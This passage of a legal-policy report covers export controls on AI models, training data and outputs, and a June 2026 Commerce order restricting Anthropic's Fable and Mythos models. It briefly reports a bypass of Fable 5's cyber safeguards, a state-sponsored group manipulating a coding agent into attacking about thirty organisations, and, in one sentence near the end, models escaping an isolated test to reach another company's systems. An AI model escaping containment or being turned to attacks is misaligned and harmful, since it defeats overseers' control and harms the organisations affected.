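China would also control more of the model than ECCN 4E091 did, which covered the finished weights but not the training methods. The Chinese draft covers weights, important intermediate versions, source code, design, and techniques for training models and running them efficiently. ChinaTalk considers China's controls on leading models mainly a way to protect intellectual property, whereas BIS was mainly worried about theft and misuse. This explains why Chinese officials would care about training methods that a foreign competitor could copy, even if nobody could use them directly for an attack.

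While officials consider the draft, Chinese companies must already register any export of the listed technologies in advance. Exports include selling or licensing the technology abroad, as well as a change that gives a foreign company control of it. The rule on foreign control follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese regulators later had the deal reversed. BIS's 4E091 had no equivalent rule for takeovers.

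Both governments exempted what is already public, but they may treat publication itself differently. An American company could take its weights out of 4E091 by posting them online. It is unclear how the Chinese exemption applies to a model that has not been released. The Chinese ministry's registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk. If so, a company such as Moonshot could need a licence to publish its next large model, which would give it a reason to publish before the rules are final.

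## Controlled technical information in AI training data and outputs

The 2025 control on model weights did not cover training data or model outputs. Existing law covers some of both, but officials have said little about how it applies to AI. According to *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a December 2025 article in Just Security, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. The State Department does not appear to have issued guidance on training models with technical data either. The closest Commerce document, from May 2025, is mainly about whom a model is for.

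### Training on controlled drawings

Suppose the Ohio drone company trains a language model on its own ITAR-controlled drawings so that its mechanics can ask about repairs. It needs no licence for this if the training takes place in the United States and only US persons can reach the files. Difficulties usually arise from the people and machines around the project. Sending the drawings to a contractor in Manila for labelling would be an export, and so would letting a Canadian engineer in Ohio open the training set to debug the model. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that access is what counts, however the company classifies its workers.

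The same reasoning applies to prompts. A mechanic who pastes a drawing into a commercial chatbot sends it to the chatbot's operator. If the operator's server is in Ireland, she has exported the drawing. If the server is in Ohio but a foreign employee reads her conversation while checking for abuse, the disclosure is a deemed export.

The exclusion for encrypted storage is of limited help because a computer ordinarily has to decrypt a drawing before using it to train a model or answer a question. The company could therefore keep an encrypted training set in Dublin, but it would normally need approval to train the model there.

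Training data often consist of sensor logs or simulations rather than engineering drawings. According to JD Supra, a data set may still be technical data if it reflects the performance specifications of a system on the Munitions List, encodes targeting parameters, or includes simulations of controlled missions.

Classifying such data takes judgement. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined how the definitions in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, apply to AI. The Arrangement controls technology only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. SIPRI thinks that general machine-learning algorithms would rarely meet that test, because they have many other uses. Raw data are not inherently enabling either, but the more a developer selects and labels them, the more clearly they show what the model is meant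 to do. A million photographs of roads, for example, become much easier to classify for export control once someone has labelled every armoured vehicle and marked where a missile should strike it.

SIPRI adds that many arms makers prepare their own data or commission special data sets, which makes the data's purpose clearer. Its approach is weakest for broad, off-the-shelf data sets that a weapons developer may also find useful. SIPRI also notes that governments interpret the same terms differently.

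### Does the trained model become controlled?

A model that steers a military drone is probably controlled because of its function. The mechanics' assistant has no such function, but it might repeat the drawings in its training data. Language models sometimes reproduce training passages word for word, particularly those that appeared many times.

The ITAR's definition of a defence article, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes "models, mockups or other items that reveal technical data" about something on the Munitions List. The drafters presumably had physical models in mind, but the phrase "other items" could fairly describe the weights of an AI model that gives users the tolerances of a controlled part. An AI company could reply that the weights store no drawing and that nobody can find a tolerance by inspecting them, but that argument is weak if anyone can get the tolerance by asking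 the model.

The company can test this by asking the model for values it knows are in the drawings. If the model answers correctly and the values are not public, the company should treat the weights as controlled. If the model fails, the company has learned only that those questions did not extract the values, and it may want a commodity jurisdiction ruling before it gives foreign staff a copy of the weights.

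A simpler option is for the company to leave the drawings out of the training data and keep them in a database, which the model searches when an authorised mechanic asks a question. The weights then contain nothing from the drawings, and the company can decide who sees each file.

Developers of general models cannot easily avoid controlled technical data, because they train on text collected from the internet. An unclassified drawing that someone posted online without permission is no longer subject to the EAR but may still be technical data under the ITAR. A developer that collects a billion pages may well have collected some drawings like this. The State Department has little reason to pursue a developer over a stray drawing that the model cannot reproduce, but the regulations do not exempt small amounts.

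### The Justice Department's rule on personal data

One federal rule addresses models that can reveal their training data, although it concerns personal information rather than weapons. The Justice Department's regulations in 28 CFR Part 202, which took effect in April 2025, limit the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to people and companies connected with those countries. The regulations rest on the President's emergency economic powers rather than on ECRA, but the department's *Data Security* describes them as "effectively export controls".

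Unlike the export lists, the regulations control data because of whom they describe and how many people they cover, according to eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). The thresholds apply to the total over twelve months:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as data on proteins | More than 1,000 people |
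| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | More than 10,000 people for each |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | More than 100,000 people |

Removing names from a data set or encrypting it does not take it below the threshold. No threshold applies to some data about the government, including precise locations at listed sensitive sites and data that a seller markets as describing soldiers or officials.

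The regulations ban selling or licensing such data to the restricted countries and to "covered persons". They also ban giving covered persons access to bulk genomic or similar biological data, even as employees or contractors. For other types of data, only companies that meet security requirements may hire covered persons, buy services from them or accept their investment.

Covered persons are, broadly, people who live in one of the six countries, people who work for its government or for a covered company, and companies at least half owned by such people. A Chinese citizen living in California counts as a US person unless the Attorney General has designated her individually. Under the deemed-export rules, however, her employer could need a licence because of her citizenship.

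In one example in the regulations, the American subsidiary of a company based in one of the six countries trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The chatbot is not meant to disclose the data but can do so when prompted. The Justice Department treats the parent's subscription as a prohibited data sale, because the subsidiary "knew or should have known" that customers could extract the data.

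This example comes closer than anything in the ITAR or the EAR to answering the question about the mechanics' assistant. The Justice Department treats a model as a way of reaching its training data if the data can be extracted and the company should have realised this. The rule does not ban the chatbot, and the subsidiary could keep selling subscriptions to American customers. Under the regulations, examples do not alter the text, so a court might read the definition more narrowly. But a company that ignored such a specific example would struggle to argue that it had no warning.

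Other examples concern the data that developers collect. A company that runs self-driving cars in the United States may not sell their location records to its parent in a restricted country to help the parent develop AI. Face scans count towards the biometric threshold even if they were taken from photographs that were already public online.

The ban on selling data covers only commercial transactions. For example, the Justice Department does not count it as a sale when an American researcher exchanges genetic data, without payment, with a colleague in a restricted country while they write a paper together. By the same logic, a developer that gave away a model's weights might fall outside the ban even if the model could reproduce medical records, although the Department has not addressed that case.

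### Training a model for a restricted military user

Commerce has said more about the purpose of training than about the data. On 13 May 2025, the day Commerce announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS warned that a company may need a licence if it knows that an AI model will serve a military-intelligence user or help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The warning covers training for organisations headquartered in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5.

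BIS listed three activities: supplying advanced AI chips to a data centre that will use them for such training, changing the use of chips that a data centre already has, and any support, contract or service by a US person that may assist the training. An American engineer who cleaned the training data for a Chinese military-intelligence agency's model could therefore need a licence even if she never sent anyone a controlled file.

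The law firm A&O Shearman says that knowledge here includes having reason to know, and that the warning can apply even when no item on the Commerce Control List is involved. BIS added that companies may not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement. Another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, thought the statement might let BIS impute knowledge to cloud companies, because it had put them on notice that Chinese customers might be training models for these purposes.

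On its face, the statement does not require a licence every time a company trains a model for a Chinese customer. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia that trains a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer has no obvious reason to expect a military use, though it may need a licence for the chips under other rules. The case is harder if the customer sells translation software to both shops and the army. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs".

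### When the answer is controlled

Just Security's article argues that a model's answer can itself be controlled information. A workable design for a missile part is equally dangerous whether an engineer or a chatbot produced it, and the regulations do not distinguish between the two. An article in Lawfare makes a more cautious claim about the EAR, that its definition of technology "arguably" includes the outputs of AI models.

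Just Security's evidence comes from the Law Reform Institute, which tested models from four leading American developers with help from an expert who had worked on commodity jurisdiction decisions for the State Department. The testers asked plain questions about several Munitions List categories and did not try to trick the models. Each model produced information that would probably be technical data in at least one category.

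The test shows that the problem is real but not how large it is. The Institute withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide, so outsiders cannot check the result. The testers themselves judged that answers would "likely" be controlled, and the State Department did not rule on them. Nobody manufactured anything to find out whether the answers were correct. Correctness also matters legally, because technical data must be "required" to make or operate a defence article, and it is hard to say that an invented tolerance is required to make a part if using it would ruin the part. The test could also understate the problem, because the models available in 2025 were weaker than today's and a hostile user would go beyond plain questions.

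#### Is the information already public?

Models learn mostly from public text, so most of their answers probably repeat information anyone could find. For example, a model that explains how a jet engine works is repeating textbook material, which the regulations do not control.

Just Security gives three reasons this does not settle every case. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that no source contains. Some public text meets the EAR's definition of published information but not the ITAR's narrower definition of the public domain. And an answer to one user is not published merely because anyone could have asked the same question.

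The first reason is the most important, and case law gives it some support. Roth's published theory did not make his later measurements public, but Judge Warren never decided whether the government could restrict a dangerous combination of public facts. A court would probably find it easier to treat an answer as controlled if it contained a new working value, such as the right temperature for curing a missile part, than if it summarised five published papers.

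#### Who is the exporter?

When a user in China asks an American model for a radar design, Just Security considers the developer the exporter. The EAR define an exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The developer decides who can open an account and which questions the model should refuse, while the user is the recipient.

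A telephone company does not become an exporter when an engineer describes a controlled part over its lines, but it only carries what the engineer says, whereas the developer's system composed the design. The comparison helps the developer more when the user supplied the information. If a Chinese company uploads its own design and asks for a translation, the American developer has revealed little that the company did not already know.

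Just Security's answer covers only closed-weight models whose developer also runs the service. If a cloud company runs another firm's model and controls the accounts, the cloud company may be the exporter, or both companies may be. An American user who obtains a design in Ohio and emails it to Poland is clearly exporting it herself.

#### How much must the developer know?

A developer that did not expect its model to output controlled information would lack the wilfulness needed for a criminal conviction, but it could still face civil penalties. Just Security points out that the developer could be liable even if a user had tricked the model into answering.

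Developers cannot reliably apply export controls to a model's answers. An expert may need hours to classify one answer, and also has to know the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Blocking every topic on the control lists would stop a great deal of lawful engineering, but ignoring the problem could mean breaking the law many times a day.

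A developer that tests its model learns what controlled information the model gives out. If the developer then does nothing, officials can more easily show that it acted knowingly. Strict liability without guidance therefore gives companies a reason not to test, since testing creates this evidence. Just Security recommends concentrating on the most sensitive subjects and giving developers incentives to find and report problems. A published list of subjects would make this practical, along with protection from penalties for developers that test for them and fix what they find.

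The same uncertainty affects work inside the laboratories. Employees, many of them foreign nationals, often use models before safeguards are added. Just Security suggests that laboratories adopt the technology control plans that universities use, with logs of who asked what. An article in Lawfare notes that even an informal conversation with a foreign national about how a model could help someone weaponise anthrax can raise ITAR problems. A laboratory could therefore need a licence to let a biosecurity expert who is a foreign national take part in a safety test.

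All of this holds whether or not access to a model counts as an export. Mayer Brown (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A user who obtains a controlled design from a model receives technology. A developer could therefore rely on the opinions when customers use its model to write emails, but not when the model explains how to make a missile part. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models went further by treating access itself as a release.

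### Copying a model through its answers

A foreign developer may want a model's general ability more than any single controlled answer. It could try to copy that ability through distillation, which means sending a strong model many prompts and training a weaker model to give similar answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions, and they can also train the small model to match the probability the large one gives each possible next word. An outsider usually sees only the text, but worked solutions to hard problems are still valuable training material.

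In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek was trying to copy American models this way. Anthropic then accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both companies were accusing competitors, and outsiders cannot examine the account records. The accusations also do not establish how much any copying helped. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 17 trillion that a trillion-weight model would need to reach the 2025 threshold. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch, but it could noticeably improve an existing one.

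Export law does little to prevent distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers. Most of the answers would concern programming or mathematics and would not be technology for any listed item. The 2025 control on weights counted the computing used to generate the teacher's answers when classifying the student model, but BIS placed no new limits on asking the questions. Under that control, a Chinese company would have needed a licence to receive the weights of a leading American model, but it could have learned from the model's answers through an ordinary account if the developer had let it open one.

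Developers can rely on their terms of service, which usually forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. They can close accounts, but collecting damages from a company in Beijing would be harder. A trade-secret claim would be difficult because the developer sells its answers to the public, although customers' use of fake identities would help its case. BIS could put the companies on the Entity List, which would restrict the chips and software they can buy from American suppliers. Whether the listing would also stop them using an American model online depends on whether that use is an export.

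Congress and the White House began to respond in 2026. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cover foreign remote access to controlled American technology, according to Lawfare. By April House members had also proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, aimed at foreign adversaries "extracting key technical features" of closed-source American models. That month the White House science office promised in a memorandum to share information about distillation campaigns with American developers and to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable, but the memorandum did not make distillation an offence.

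Any law against distillation would have to distinguish it from ordinary use. A student who asks a model for a hundred worked proofs and a company that collects a million send the same kind of question, and the company can spread its requests over thousands of accounts. Following the Justice Department's chatbot example, Congress could forbid a developer to sell access when it knows, or should know, that a restricted company is using the answers to train a rival model. Developers would then have to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, which is far easier than deciding whether each answer is technical data.

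## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models

If a model gives a foreign user a controlled design, its developer may have exported the design. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further, telling Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its Fable and Mythos models, whatever they asked. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide the same evening. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

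### A voluntary review and a launch

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It created a voluntary framework under which developers could offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Trump also told federal agencies to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities by a deadline in August. He did not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model.

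Anthropic was already limiting access to Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. It had given the model only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, for defensive use. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small number of these partners and Fable 5 to the public.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look useful for a cyberattack. Anthropic made them strict enough to block many harmless requests so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because only vetted cyber defenders are supposed to use it.

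The government had seen the model before the launch, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had also approved the release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026), but that claim comes only from Anthropic's side.

### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to apply for an individual licence before supplying either model to any other country, or to a foreign person anywhere, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement applied to a French engineer in Anthropic's offices as well as to a user in Paris. It took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened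 "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

Formally, the order was a licence requirement rather than a ban, and access for Americans and green-card holders needed no licence. But exporters normally apply for a licence to supply a particular customer, and Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, with no reliable way to check their nationality as they logged on. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

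Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, a private notice that imposes a licence requirement on one company. BIS has sent several to chip companies, including one to Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China. Those letters usually concerned hardware and particular customers. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a former State Department legal adviser considered the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

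### Two accounts of the reason

Both sides agree that the dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a way to get past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but they disagree about how serious the bypass was and how Anthropic responded.

The government said little officially. In his letter Lutnick mentioned the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but he gave no evidence that this was happening or likely. The fullest public account came from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes him as saying that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that it had refused, and that the export control was a last resort. According to Semafor's *US releases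 powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

Anthropic gave a different account, saying that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It described the software flaws in question as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them. It added that no tester had found a method that would unlock Fable 5's cyber abilities generally. It later tested several weaker models, including competitors', and reported that they could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that no leading developer could release a new model if regulators applied this standard to everyone.

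Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because neither side has published the Amazon report. Anthropic was judging its own product, and Sacks was defending his former colleagues. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, which suggests that its view was not unusual. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

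### From partial release to withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June and stayed in almost daily contact. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards" allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex named them, and Semafor put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the listed organisations and their foreign employees, or to let its own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Lutnick could change the list "at any time".

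The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. That makes sense if officials were mainly worried about unknown users, since they could vet a hundred organisations but not the public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. According to Thomas and colleagues, who reported on his letter, Anthropic had agreed:

- to look for security risks in the models and deal with them,
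- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Lutnick kept the right to impose the requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

| Date | Government action | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | Open to the public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for every foreign person | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
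| 26 June | Exemption for listed organisations and Anthropic's staff | Off for everyone | Listed American organisations regain access |
| 30 June | Requirement withdrawn | Open to the public again from 1 July | Listed organisations, with talks on adding others |

In its announcement, Anthropic went beyond these conditions, promising to give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, let them test the safeguards, and set aside computing power for government research. It also kept consulting the government about which other domestic and foreign partners could have access to Mythos 5.

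The conditions were unusual because they covered models that did not yet exist. A normal export licence sets terms for the item and customer in the application. Here the company made promises about future releases in return for the government withdrawing its control on two current models, and the government could enforce those promises by threatening to shut the models down again.

### The two legal grounds

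One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The power is not limited to particular countries, so it suits a worldwide control, but Congress expected the department to follow some procedure before using it. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), House members asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice before it identified the models as an emerging technology.

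Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The best argument for his position is that an interim control would be of little use in an emergency if officials had to finish a long consultation first. However, if the Commerce Department can skip consultation whenever it calls a control interim, Congress's procedure does not restrict it much.

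The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, covers the risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. It does not require BIS to show that the technology is new or to consult the public. But it specifies the countries, which include China, Russia and Venezuela and exclude Canada and France.

Both provisions depend on the assumptions that the EAR regulate models and that letting a person use one over the internet is an export.

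### Is a model "technology"?

The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not machine-readable object code. If a finished model were only object code, showing it to a Chinese engineer in California would not be an export. Commerce therefore needed the models to count as technology if it wanted to reach foreign people inside the United States.

Under the EAR, information counts as technology only if it is required to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, points out that Lutnick did not name such an item. It adds that the 2025 control covered model weights, and that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The word "models" has been in the EAR's definition of technology since at least 1996, long before people used it to refer to chatbots.

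Commerce could argue that the weights are technology because nobody can run the model without them. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit the rules best. That argument would cover Anthropic's foreign engineers who work with the weights, but not its customers, who never receive them.

The department could also argue that the model is information for making the software used in cyberattacks. Some of that software is on the Commerce Control List, and Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers a model's answers about it. The argument is weakest on whether the model is "required" to make the software. Skilled people wrote such software long before Mythos existed, so the model speeds up the work but isn't required for it, except perhaps where it finds a flaw that nobody else has found. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick restricted the models themselves,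 not particular answers.

Harvard Law Review also suggests Anthropic could argue that Fable 5 fell under the exclusion for published software because it was widely available to the public. This defence is weaker than it looks, because software counts as published only if the public can obtain it and pass it on freely. Millions of people could use Fable 5, but nobody outside the company could download or copy it.

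### Is using a model online an export?

The three BIS advisory opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, count against treating online use as an export. Suppose a German accountant uses an American tax program through her web browser. She sends figures and gets results, but the program stays on a server in Virginia. Under the opinions, the program's operator has not exported it, because she receives no technology or source code. A person who uses Fable 5 also sends text and gets text back, while the model stays on the server.

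Companies relied heavily on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. An advisory opinion is not a regulation, so BIS can change its position, but companies could reasonably have expected it to announce the change publicly. The private letter to Anthropic left other cloud companies unsure whether they could still rely on the old advice.

BIS also wrote in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because the person has not learned anything from it yet. Harvard Law Review concludes that treating an ordinary conversation with Fable 5 as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

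According to the essay, Commerce would probably reply that foreign rivals can copy a model through distillation, by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic has complained about this. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, and BIS does not treat releasing object code to a foreign colleague as a deemed export of the source code. A company that collects millions of answers to train a rival model might be receiving something like the technology, but a student in Lyon who asks for help with an essay is not.

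A more ambitious argument is that export controls exist to keep dangerous abilities away from hostile militaries, and that a model is just as useful to them through a service as it is as a file. Reddie writes that officials increasingly see access this way. This is a good reason for Congress to control access, as a bill the House passed in January would do, but a weaker reason to conclude that existing law already does. The bill might suggest that existing law does not, but legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

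Online access is also hard to license. Export rules assume separate transfers that an official can examine one by one. A model that millions of people use all day does not produce such transfers, so Commerce could only allow or forbid use as a whole. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the department would have to defend the order as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on the same disputed facts as the rest of the episode.

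The order thus applied most clearly to Anthropic's own foreign engineers, who were among the people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

### A military-intelligence rule applied everywhere

Even if access to a model is an export, the government has to explain why a rule about military intelligence in certain countries justifies a licence requirement for Canadians. Its best answer is that people can easily fake their location and identity online, so an intelligence unit in Shanghai could open an account in the name of a Canadian company. Anthropic would have had trouble dismissing this risk, because it had accused Chinese developers of reaching its models through fraudulent accounts.

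There was also evidence that hostile governments want access to such models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had manipulated its coding agent into attacking roughly thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for fearing military-intelligence use. But it calls it "without precedent" to require a licence on these grounds for every foreign person, whatever the country or use.

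Concern about false accounts justifies stricter identity checks or a pause on new customers, but it less clearly justifies barring a French employee whom Anthropic had already hired and could identify. Lutnick also did not say which military-intelligence uses he feared. BIS requires worldwide licences for some items, such as technology for producing certain toxins, but it publishes those requirements and the reasons for them in advance.

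Another possible legal basis for the order was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), under which Treasury sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the use of that Act to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and according to Harvard Law Review it is an even weaker basis for the order than the EAR. Sanctions also normally target a particular foreign country or person, not an American company's entire foreign market.

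### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion is an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and employs software developers who work from Canada. It blamed only the government, since Anthropic had obeyed the order under threat of penalties, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported.

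Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that no export classification covers a model that customers use through the cloud. That is probably true, but an is-informed letter can require a licence for an item that has no classification of its own, so Legion could not win on that argument alone. Its better argument was that Commerce can control only exports, and that using a model online is not an export.

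Legion would have had a difficult case. ECRA limits judicial review, so Legion would have had to show that Commerce had gone entirely beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Judges also defer to the government on national security. In June, Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against assuming that the government would lose, because commentators had confidently predicted the quick defeat of the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, which was still in force. In September the D.C. Circuit, which hears appeals from the court Legion chose, upheld one of the two supply-chain designations.

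Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion withdrew the lawsuit, and no judge ruled on whether a model is technology, whether online access is an export or whether the worldwide scope was lawful. Commerce can therefore use the same theory again, and a company that receives such a letter can raise the same objections.

### Effects on allies, staff and other developers

Foreign customers lost access without warning. Some businesses had built the models into their daily work and had to stop partway through tasks, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They write that continuity plans had not prepared companies for this, because such plans usually cover a supplier's failure, not a ban by the supplier's government. Most customers also had no claim under their contracts. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

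Allies did not get special treatment when access resumed. The AUKUS exemption works through approved countries and vetted companies, but the list of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 only for American institutions, so a British bank with strong security remained cut off. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for access when Lutnick lifted the controls.

Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not exaggerate what happened. He says the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That is plausible, since Americans lost access too. But for a European hospital planning its computer systems, whether it may lose a model matters more than the reason.

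Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis afterwards. Europe, Russia and China each paid for their own systems, even though Europe was an ally. A leading AI model is harder to reproduce than that comparison suggests, because it needs constant replacement, but customers can switch more cheaply to one that already exists. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that buyers will accept inferior alternatives if American controls are too strict. European satellite customers did much the same when a manufacturer offered them satellites without American parts.

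The order would have kept Anthropic's foreign staff away from the models for two weeks. The exemption of 26 June covered them because of their employer, regardless of nationality, much as the 2025 control on weights would have done. Rozenshtein thinks a lasting restriction on staff would make it very difficult for American laboratories to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on.

On 26 June, at the government's request but without a public export order, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company called this a short-term step and said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default" (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier presumably made the request harder to refuse. HSF Kramer therefore asks how voluntary the review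 under the 2 June order is.

### The case for acting fast

Commerce could not have written an ordinary rule in time, because officials would have had to define the dangerous abilities, consult other agencies and probably invite comments while a model they believed unsafe stayed on sale. The is-informed letter it sent instead took effect the evening it arrived. Just Security's article criticises the order but concedes that Commerce may have had no other tool, because the administration had not accepted broader safety rules for AI.

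A fast order was also easier to justify for an online model than it would have been for one whose weights had been published. When the State Department told Defense Distributed to take down its gun files, thousands of people already had copies. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 everywhere within hours and switch it back on later. The shutdown was expensive, but if the order was a mistake, it could be corrected, as Judge Warren had argued about blocking the hydrogen bomb article.

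The American models also had a lead to protect. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared Kimi K3, the leading Chinese open-weight model, with the best closed models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of software attack on any of 41 test flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. The institutes ran the closed models with their safeguards off, so the test shows what someone who bypassed the safeguards might be able to do, not what an ordinary customer could do.

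Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, said the department had worked quickly to keep America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security". During the two weeks, Anthropic improved its classifier and promised to share information, though it is unclear how much of this it would have done anyway. The company says it had already planned to look for weaknesses and fix them.

### What the order could not do

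Export law restricts access by nationality, but people of any nationality can exploit a flaw in a safeguard. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users, it could have complied by blocking them and leaving Fable 5 open to every American, including criminals. The order removed the suspected danger only because the company could not block foreign users alone. A safety law would have required Anthropic to fix the safeguard or withdraw the model from everyone.

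The order also took the models from defenders, who had been using Mythos 5 to look for flaws before attackers found them. An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis concludes that the shutdown hurt defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. An order about customers would also not cover harm that a model causes during its developer's own tests. In July OpenAI disclosed an incident that involved no foreign customer, in which its models escaped a supposedly isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

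Critics objected most strongly to the process. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the order as the mandatory approval system that Trump had ruled out ten days earlier, with even less procedure than the voluntary system. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, makes a similar criticism, calling export control the "fastest and least answerable" instrument the administration had. Anthropic favours a power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with clear procedures and technical evidence.

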